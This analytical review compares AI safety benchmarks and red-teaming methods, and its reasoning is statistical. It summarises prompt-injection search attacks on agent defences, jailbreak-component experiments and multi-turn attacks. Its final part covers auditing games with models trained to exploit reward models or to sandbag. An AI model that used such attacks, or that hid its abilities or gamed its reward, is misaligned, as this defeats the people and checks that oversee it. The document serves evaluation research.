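Most red teams test one model at a time, but developers run the same benchmarks on dozens or hundreds of models. Evaluators can therefore compare two benchmarks without matching individual failures, by calculating the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the models. If both benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests, models that refuse more often on one should also refuse more often on the other.

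Each model supplies one data point, so a correlation between benchmarks can depend heavily on which models the evaluator includes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared several safety tests for AI agents. In R-Judge, models read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were safe. In AgentHarm, models act as agents and receive harmful tasks. Across seven models, those better at recognising safe records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Models from the same developer also tend to behave alike, so 18 models from eight developers provide less evidence than 18 unrelated ones would.

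### Convergent and discriminant validity

Convergent validity is the degree to which tests said to measure the same thing give matching results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

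A score supports a claim about one particular trait only if tests of that trait give similar results and tests of different traits give different results. The degree to which tests of different traits give different results is called discriminant validity. If scores on mathematics tests matched scores on history tests as closely as they matched scores on other mathematics tests, the mathematics tests might only be measuring general ability.

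Benchmarks can also correlate because they use the same testing method. Two multiple-choice tests may rank models alike because some models are better at multiple choice. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by each of several methods, to separate the effect of the trait from that of the method.

Existing benchmarks don't form such a neat grid, so Desai and colleagues adapted the idea. They collected 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, ran all of them on 53 models, and gave the same label to benchmarks whose developers described similar aims. The seven safety labels were refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection (recognising unsafe text), ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. They left out four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the median one, and the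 four whose rankings had depended on answer formatting, which left 48 benchmarks.

### Safety tests with the same label

Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked the models similarly. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower. Correlations among the refusal, safety-detection and bias benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A model that a company chose for its high score on one of these benchmarks could therefore do worse than its rivals on another with the same label.

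The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so the result isn't due to old, weak models.

A low correlation between two benchmarks doesn't show that either is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several dimensions, and compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs that don't have to rise and fall together, and nobody would reject a sign because it correlates poorly with the others. A model's bias could likewise include both the stereotypes it repeats and the decisions it makes about people, even if the two aren't closely related.

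Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) go further in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They consider it a mistake to validate safety benchmarks against one another at all, because the benchmarks target different harms rather than one shared competence. This is a reasonable defence of the individual benchmarks, but it makes their shared labels harder to defend. Readers who see that a model scored 95% for "refusal" in one report and 60% in another will naturally assume that both figures measure the same thing.

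Benchmark developers often leave what they are measuring vague. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. With so few common definitions, it isn't surprising that benchmarks with the same label disagree.

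The review also suggests that two benchmarks might agree because they share the same limitations. It found that 68% of the benchmarks used single-turn exchanges, 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and 81% covered only risks that their developers had defined in advance. For example, two single-turn benchmarks could rank every model identically and both miss failures that appear only in long conversations.

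### The effect of a shared format

Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared scoring format predicts similar rankings better than a shared concept does. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free responses that software compares with a correct answer, and free responses that an AI judge grades. A regression that included both features gave a coefficient of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. SGBench's multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-response refusal tests.

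This comparison can't fully separate the effect of a test's format from the effect of what it measures. Of the ten refusal tests, only SGBench's multiple-choice test did not use an AI judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests used one. Reasoning and comprehension tests also tend to rank models alike because both depend on general ability. Some of the apparent effect of format may therefore come from the difference between ability and refusal. A cleaner experiment would give the same models the same harmful requests in both formats.

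Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately. Scores for different kinds of bias on the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks. The opposite would be expected if the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct traits.

Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Ignoring the direction of the correlations, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A newer model's higher BBQ score may therefore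 mean only that it reasons better. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ was the only bias benchmark in OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Item response theory

A benchmark score treats all prompts as equal. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates a trait for each test-taker along with the properties of each question. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

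P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from models below it. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%.

If two models have traits of +1 and −1, they respond safely to a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 88% and 12% of the time, respectively. If the prompt's discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. The prompt with the higher discrimination shows much more clearly which model has more of the trait.

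This helps when nearly every model does well. On a benchmark of Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models handled more than 95% of the prompts safely. The estimated traits of those 67 still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, because the calculation accounts for which prompts each model failed. However, those estimates depend on few failures, so the order of the best models may be less certain than the wide range suggests.

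Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model separately to eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 AI models. This gave each AI model an estimated trait for each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete scores, looking for a few underlying dimensions that could reproduce the correlations between the benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

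| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, where models score well by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests thus tended to refuse more of these harmless ones too.

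An average of the three scores is therefore close to meaningless. The average correlation between them is −0.18, so a gain on two of the benchmarks tends to come with a loss on the other. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing raises the score brings the average correlation to 0.78, but the combined score then measures strictness, and a model that refuses everything would score well.

The researchers named the factors after the content of the benchmarks, but the scoring methods in the right-hand column of the table may also explain the groupings. Each factor contains benchmarks with similar scoring methods, and the two benchmarks scored by matching set phrases form their own factor. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, much like HarmBench, so its scoring may be why it falls outside the refusal factor. With only eight benchmarks, this pattern could also be a coincidence. Grading the saved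 AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge would help show whether scoring is responsible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, not validated traits, and say they can't clearly tell from the data whether there are two factors or three.

### Why two studies seem to disagree about refusal

One study found that refusal benchmarks often rank models differently, while another found a correlation of 0.89 between two such benchmarks. Both results can be right because the studies differ in several ways.

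| | Desai and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests labelled as refusal | 10 | 5 |
| Models in the comparison | 53 | 134 |
| Scoring of the refusal tests | AI judges for nine, multiple choice for one | Language models for three, a classifier for one, set phrases for one |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 |
| Longest response allowed | 200 tokens (word fragments) | 1,024 tokens |

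The biggest difference is that Desai and colleagues describe the range of correlations across all 45 pairs of their ten tests, whereas the figure of 0.89 comes from a single pair of similar tests. Their ten tests included a multiple-choice test, a jailbreak test (attempts to get around a model's refusals) and tests in German, French and Spanish. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also labelled AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer as tests of harm refusal, but neither belonged to the refusal factor, so in their data too the label covers tests that behave differently.

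The choice of models probably matters as well. The larger study included community-made role-play models such as MythoMax, which refuse few requests, alongside much stricter models. Two tests are more likely to produce similar rankings when the models differ this widely.

Differences between judges are another likely cause, because the smaller study used several judges across its nine judged tests. The lower token limit could also have an effect. If a model opens with a long warning and then complies, a judge given only the first 200 tokens may record a refusal.

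Random variation from the higher temperature is a weaker explanation. With hundreds of prompts per test, it would add only a few percentage points of error to each score. That is too little to turn a strong correlation into a negative one unless the models' true scores were very close. Both studies include HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so comparing the correlation between those two benchmarks in each study would show how much the models, judges and settings contribute to the difference.

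The studies agree about over-refusal. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal tests. They also predicted responses to individual prompts with a simpler form of item response theory that gives every prompt the same discrimination. Giving each model separate traits for refusal and over-refusal improved these predictions more than separating any other pair of labels. But their shared-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship, so this result doesn't rule out a single trait that helps on one kind of test and hurts on the other, which is how the larger study describes refusal strictness.

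Tests of harmful compliance can also agree when their set-ups are very different. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with 50 forbidden requests sent using three known jailbreak techniques. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation across 19 models was 0.72. Both tests used OpenAI models as judges, but replacing AgentHarm's score with refusal rates from a Google judge only lowered the correlation to 0.67. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, because the sample included so few developers.

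### Several traits within HarmBench

Researchers often treat HarmBench as the standard test of refusal, so it matters whether its score represents a single trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, the models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the prompts, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

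HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests that come with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, using either one trait per AI model or three, one for each kind of request. They measured error by log-loss, which is lower when the predictions give more probability to what actually happened. The best one-trait statistical model had a log-loss of 0.322, and the three-trait one had 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from roughly 72% to 77%. The three-trait model did better in all five random splits of the data.

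Copyright was the most distinct trait. It correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the traits for direct and contextual requests, which correlated with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, whereas refusing to help with a weapon depends on whether it classifies the request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but the improvement was much smaller, from 0.293 to 0.278, so the case against a single score is strongest for copyright.

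Combining different kinds of requests into one refusal score can create misleading differences between developers. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, the two groups still differed on 13 individual items. When they matched the models separately on each kind of request, the groups differed on only one. This doesn't prove that the developers' models are alike, because the sample had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and matching on narrower scores can hide real differences.

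HELM Safety also replaces HarmBench's classifier with its own pair of AI judges, and the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top score. The pattern might change with other judges.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The traits within HarmBench are related to one another, and two benchmarks that mix related traits in similar proportions will rank models similarly. The larger study also kept only 296 HarmBench items, compared with 398 in the audit, so the two studies may not have covered the same mix of requests.

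### Safety scores and general capability

In 2024, some researchers were concerned that safety benchmarks mostly reward more capable models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They calculated the first principal component of models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which is the weighted combination of scores that differs most between models. It captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then correlated this score with the results of each safety benchmark.

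MT-Bench scores, which come from an AI judge grading conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by that standard these "alignment" tests were hard to distinguish from tests of capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same work, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

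Later work supports this only for some kinds of test. Desai and colleagues found that ethics benchmarks were nearly as hard to separate from capability benchmarks as capability benchmarks were from one another. Privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores were also strongly related to capability, but more capable models scored worse. Across ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was on average only 0.04 stronger than the correlation with the other safety labels.

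Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on two academic tests of general knowledge with how the models behaved as agents and under attack. They later added more models to two of the comparisons.

| Outcome | Correlation with knowledge, original models | After adding more models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at ordinary customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |
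| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary tasks, but knowledge had no consistent relationship with safe behaviour. The changes after adding models were small enough to be due to chance.

The correlation can also depend on how a single test is scored. R-Judge results correlated at 0.71 with knowledge when the score gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but at 0.16 when it counted safe records alone. The safetywashing finding therefore seems to hold better for tests of whether a model can recognise a problem or choose the right answer than for tests of whether it will do something harmful.

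A weak or negative correlation with capability doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledged. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The safest of the 18 models by that measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did poorly on most of the other tests, so its score may partly reflect incompetence.

A model looks safer when it scores low on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so we can't tell from its score whether it lacked the knowledge or declined to share it.

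### Matching rankings and different failures

Even a perfect correlation across models doesn't show that two tests find the same failures in any one model. Suppose one benchmark contains only requests about fraud and another only requests about privacy. Five models fail on 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the fraud requests, and each has the same failure rate on the privacy requests, perhaps because some developers put more effort into safety training than others. The correlation is 1, but the benchmarks have no failures in common. Fixing the worst model's fraud failures might leave its privacy failures unchanged.

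Two tests can also find the same failures yet have a correlation near zero. If five models share four weaknesses and fail at almost the same rate, small random differences will determine their ranking on each test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with similar benchmark scores can still get different verdicts on many individual prompts. Among their 134 models, 41 pairs had scores so close that a 40-item test couldn't separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in a typical pair still got different verdicts on 1,052 of roughly 5,000 prompts. Some of those differences would appear if the same model took the tests twice, especially on TruthfulQA, where repeated tests often change the verdict. But even the most similar pair of models in the study differed on 284 prompts.

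## Human, automated and fixed-prompt testing of the same systems

Human red-teaming costs too much to run on dozens of models, so it is hard to compare with automated testing by correlating results across many models. A few studies have instead tested the same targets with two or more methods. Their headline results appear to conflict, mainly because the studies counted attackers differently. In one, people beat an automated search by 100% to 69%, and in another, automation beat people by 69.5% to 47.6%.

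### A crowd against one search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while an attacker plants text in the material it reads. AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, and the researchers ran one of them, a single text template, alongside an automated search. In the search, one language model proposed attack texts, another graded how close each came to succeeding, and the more promising ones fed into the next round, for up to 800 queries per scenario. Two rows of the results show how far apart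 the methods were:

| Target | Success rate of fixed template | Success rate of search | Median queries to the search's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts, because the template is a single text and the search could try hundreds. The paper gives both success rates for four models, each with no added defence and with seven different defences, and the agreement between the two rankings varies by model. On GPT-5 Mini, the template failed against all eight set-ups, so its results can't rank them, while the search's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of rates works out at 0.83, but on the other two models it is only 0.39 and 0.32.

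The template and the search roughly agreed on the best defence. Against a filter called PIGuard, the template had its lowest success rate, or tied for it, on every model, and the search had its lowest on three of the four. But a developer who chose PIGuard because the template succeeded only 0% or 1% of the time would have had a defence that the search got past in 49% to 71% of cases.

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competition and the search shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. The search succeeded on 20 of them (69%), and the participants succeeded on all 29. However, the paper counts a human success whenever any participant succeeded, and it reports only that fewer than 500 people usually tried each scenario.

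Pooling people in this way has the same effect as allowing more attempts. If 200 people each had only a 2% chance of breaking any given scenario, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them broke it. The group would probably break 28 or 29 of the 29 scenarios, even though most people failed on most of them.

The search, by contrast, had one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues report that its results varied a lot between runs and that it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several new runs would probably help more than one longer run. Three runs would break 97% of the scenarios if the search had a 69% chance on each one every time, but more runs would add nothing if it could never break nine of them. The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

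The ranking is different when the search is compared with individuals. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, presumably 22, which is two more than the search. The search did better than the other two people. A lead of two scenarios is far too small to show that the best person was better than the search, and participants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

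The pooled figure is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether anyone can break a defence. Somebody could in all 29 cases, and there are many real attackers too. But the figure isn't evidence that a typical red-teamer finds more than a program does.

Dividing successes by submissions would be a worse measure. In the competition's tables for defended systems, between 0.0% and 43.7% of submissions succeeded, even though competitors eventually beat every challenge. Some of these rates also make a defense look harmful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without a filter from the company Protect AI and 32.5% succeeded with it, although a filter that can only block text is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition rewarded people for shortening attacks that already worked, so successful participants had a reason to keep submitting, and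 the rate partly reflects how they spent their time.

### Volunteers who chose their own method

The result in favour of automation comes from *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The challenges were on Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode, where volunteers try to break into AI systems built as puzzles. About 2% of attempts succeeded, but the paper mainly compares the share of challenges that users eventually solved. Users who wrote software to make some or all of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried that way, while those who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6%.

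The paper concludes that automation does best on challenges that reward systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes do better on those that call for creative reasoning. In its table, automation has the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but many of these comparisons involve only a few people. On a challenge called Turtle, automation succeeded 75% of the time and manual work 8%, but only about four users automated. On Extractor, which attracted the most users, manual work succeeded slightly more often, 33% to 27%.

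The speed comparison is harder to trust. The paper reports that successful manual attempts were 5.2 times faster, but the medians it gives, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of nearly 8. It also gives a manual solving time for a challenge that, according to its table, nobody solved by hand. Mulla and colleagues also point out that a user who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has little reason to write a program, so users mostly automate challenges that take longer.

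Users chose their own method, so the 22-point gap could come from the automation or from the people who chose it. A rough calculation from the paper's table shows that the gap isn't explained by users automating easier challenges. If manual users had tried the same mix of challenges as the automators, and succeeded on each at their actual rate, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as the 47.6% they did solve.

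Effort is a more likely explanation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The researchers also used the number of requests to classify sessions, and their initial rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual. A visitor who left after three unsuccessful prompts therefore counted as a manual failure. Such visitors were probably common, since half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer across the whole site.

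Automation makes those extra attempts possible, so a company deciding how to spend a testing budget may not want to adjust for them. But the people who automated were presumably also more skilled and more determined, and any success due to those traits shouldn't be attributed to the software. Randomly assigning people to work by hand or with a program would separate the effect of automation from the effects of skill and determination. The current labels also mix the methods, because 187 of the 347 cases counted as automated included manual sessions by the same person.

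Crucible's manual users together solved 28 of the 30 challenges and its automators solved 29, so the gap of 22 percentage points between individuals is much smaller when users are pooled. In both studies, a large crowd working by hand broke nearly everything, and one side had a clear advantage only when the other had far fewer attempts.

### Harms outside the contest

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, a reply from September 2026, objects that contests such as the Crucible study have to decide in advance what counts as a win. It proposes two separate scores, one for search within a stated threat model and another for how quickly evaluators discover kinds of harm that model leaves out. It predicts that automation will win on the first, and that the second will need evaluators from outside the developers' language and culture.

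The paper draws an analogy with bank security. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, which was sound. But when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and the exploitation of human procedures, which better mathematical attacks would not have revealed.

The paper also reports a small experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B received 75 fixed HarmBench requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the 75 English requests produced an unsafe response, but 35 of the 375 requests in other languages did (9.3%). A third of the requests included a longer context, and these produced 24 of the 35 failures.

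These figures are rough. Software translated the requests, a small classifier judged the responses, and no native speaker checked its verdicts. The 375 requests are the same 75 in five languages, so they provide less information than 375 different ones would. The experiment also originally included 25 copyright requests per language, which were later dropped. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so it appeared safe in Yoruba only because it wrote the language poorly.

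The experiment supports the claim that an English list misses failures affecting other users. It is weaker evidence that human red-teamers are needed to find them, because software found all 35 once a researcher had chosen the languages. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that software won't detect a missing category by itself. It says this would be refuted if an automated attacker, limited to an English-centred list of harms, found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do. Neither the prompt injection competition nor Crucible tested this.

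### Random and expert combinations of the same techniques

People and programs usually differ in their tools as well as their judgement. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, used the same tools for both. These were 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random and one experienced red-teamer specified 500, with both sets spread roughly evenly over the same 23 core techniques. The results, published in July 2026, cover four leading models tested on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

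| Model | Successful random combinations (of 1,000) | Successful expert combinations (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A combination counted as a success if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of the five domains. To save money, the team first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, then on 24 others, and dropped any that worked on fewer than half. A zero in the table therefore means that no combination passed all three stages, though the model may still have given harmful answers.

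The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert had half as many combinations. Per combination, the expert succeeded 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. But counting only combinations leaves out the expert's time and years of practice. The expert already knew which components tended to work, included those consistently and left out the ones that usually didn't. As a result, many of the 385 successes on Grok probably rely on the same few components, so they are not 385 separate weaknesses, and one repair might stop a large number at once.

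The judge's errors may also have lowered the counts. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successful. If those error rates applied to every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. The judge presumably missed fewer successes by the strongest combinations, since 385 of them reached 75%, but some that truly worked on 80% or 90% of requests may have been measured below that threshold.

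Timm and colleagues also found that the success rates of random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of the two vulnerable models with the five domains. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and didn't uncover different kinds of vulnerability.

The correlation does not fully support that conclusion. It shows that both pools did best in the same domains, but they could have done so with different components. The expert could also use only the 67 components that the random pool drew on, which made new kinds of vulnerability almost impossible to find. A red-teamer free to invent techniques might have found something that neither pool contains.

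The expert's combinations were also more likely than the random ones to work in three or more domains. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, the host summarises Gleave's explanation, which is that people are still better than hill-climbing search at recognising patterns that generalise. Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing an attack and keeping the changes that help. Gleave may be right, but the experiment didn't test this, because it compared the expert with combinations drawn at random, without using earlier results. A program that learned from its first few hundred results would have been much harder to beat.

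The agreement on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is similarly limited, because both pools excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws puts the success rate of such combinations below about 0.3%, but Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The exclusion may well matter, since on AgentDojo a fixed template scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini and the search scored 75%.

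### Single prompts and whole conversations

In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised reliance on single-prompt safety tests. Business Standard reports that the company recommends simulated conversations in which another AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's reasoning that people extract harmful information "through gradual escalation", so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

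Under that scoring rule, each reply is another chance to fail, so a comparison with single prompts has to account for those extra chances before it can show that escalation makes conversations more dangerous.

The networking and security company Cisco tested 15 models from five developers with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the success rates of both kinds of attack for several of the models. The conversations contained 6,986 prompts, or about 4.8 each. The last column of the table shows the success rate that 4.8 independent attempts would produce at the single-prompt rate, if all requests were equally easy.

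| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, repetition could account for nearly all of the increase. Claude's fourfold rise is about what five unrelated prompts would produce, so it does not show that Claude gives way under sustained pressure. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.7% is higher than repetition can easily explain, even with a margin of error of around 9 percentage points, which assumes Cisco divided the conversations evenly and gave each model about 97. Either the escalation worked or the conversations pursued easier goals.

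The goals almost certainly differed somewhat. Nova Micro failed less than half as often in conversations as on single prompts, and SC Media reports that two other Amazon models also did better in conversations. A capable attacker with the same requests shouldn't do worse with more turns, because they can always open with the prompt that works by itself. Most likely, the two tests contained different requests or types of attack. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) found that single-prompt failures clustered in a few attack types and a few kinds of content, including hate speech and specialised advice. A model that is weak in just those areas would fail often on the single prompts and much less often in conversations about other things.

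The models also rank differently on the two tests. The rank correlation is 0.6 for the five models in the table and 0.8 without Nova Micro, but a news story picked out these five, so they are not a fair sample of the 15. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the Claude models were among the best on single prompts, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. A different mix of attacks could easily change the order too, because the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart within each of Cisco's five conversational strategies.

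Switching on reasoning made as much difference as changing the model. It cut Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A benchmark team and a red team that tested Grok 4.1 Fast with different reasoning settings could therefore report failure rates more than 40 percentage points apart without either having made a mistake.

### Whether the methods found the same failures

None of these studies reports how many individual failures two methods both found. They report success rates or counts, from which readers can work out only which targets both methods broke.

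| Study | Methods compared | What it reports | Overlap in targets broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Pooled people and one search | Success rates by scenario | 20 of 29 (0.69) |
| Mulla and colleagues | Manual and automated users | Success rates by challenge | 27 of 30 (0.90) |
| Timm and colleagues | Random and expert combinations | Counts, rates by domain and the effect of single components | Not available |
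| Cisco | Single prompts and conversations | Success rates by model and type of attack | Not available |

The first figure follows because the participants succeeded in every scenario, including all 20 in which the search succeeded. On Crucible, manual users missed two challenges and those who automated their attacks missed a different one, leaving 27 that both groups solved.

An overlap of 0.90 is not a good reason to drop one of the methods, because a person and a program can break the same challenge through different weaknesses. A developer who repairs the weakness the program found may leave the other open. These figures also can't be used in a capture-recapture estimate of what both methods missed, because the organisers set the list of targets and already know its length. A developer would want to know how many undiscovered ways there are to break each target, and counting broken targets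 gives no information about that.

The competition run by Nasr and colleagues already provides data for a better comparison. It produced 265 successful human attacks against one defence and 178 against another, and the automated search attacked both defences as well. The researchers noticed no strategy in the search's attacks that was completely new to the published literature, but they don't report how many of its strategies the competitors had also used. To measure the overlap, two people could sort all the attacks by technique without knowing where each one came from.

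## Tests on models with planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's failures, so researchers can't fully check what two testing methods find in it. They can instead deliberately train an unwanted behaviour into a test model. Because they know what the fault is, they can count how often each method misses it and how often each reports a planted fault in a model that has none.

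Suppose ten models have a planted fault, ten don't, and two methods flag the same eight models, giving an overlap of 1. If only four of the eight are faulty, each method has flagged 40% of the faulty models and 40% of the clean ones, so its flags don't help tell them apart. Now suppose that one method flags five of the faulty models, the other flags the remaining five, and neither flags a clean one. The overlap is 0, but every flag is correct and the two methods together have found all ten faulty models. Most people who didn't know which models were faulty would trust the first pair of methods more.

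### Human teams

Researchers call these tests auditing games. One group plants a fault, and another investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. This produced dozens of odd behaviors. One, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, was recommending bottled water too often. To win, a team had to work out the objective behind the behaviors.

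*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model messages, while the others also had its weights and training data. This fits the idea that access matters more than skill, but if exactly one team had failed for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would have been this one.

People did worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, some of which a red team had trained to hide their abilities under certain conditions. The investigators could question the models, examine their internals or train them further, but they couldn't reliably tell which ones were underperforming on purpose. False positives were a problem, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December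 2025*. A game with only faulty models would not have revealed this, because an investigator who accused every model would have got a perfect score.

### Three auditing agents and ten faults

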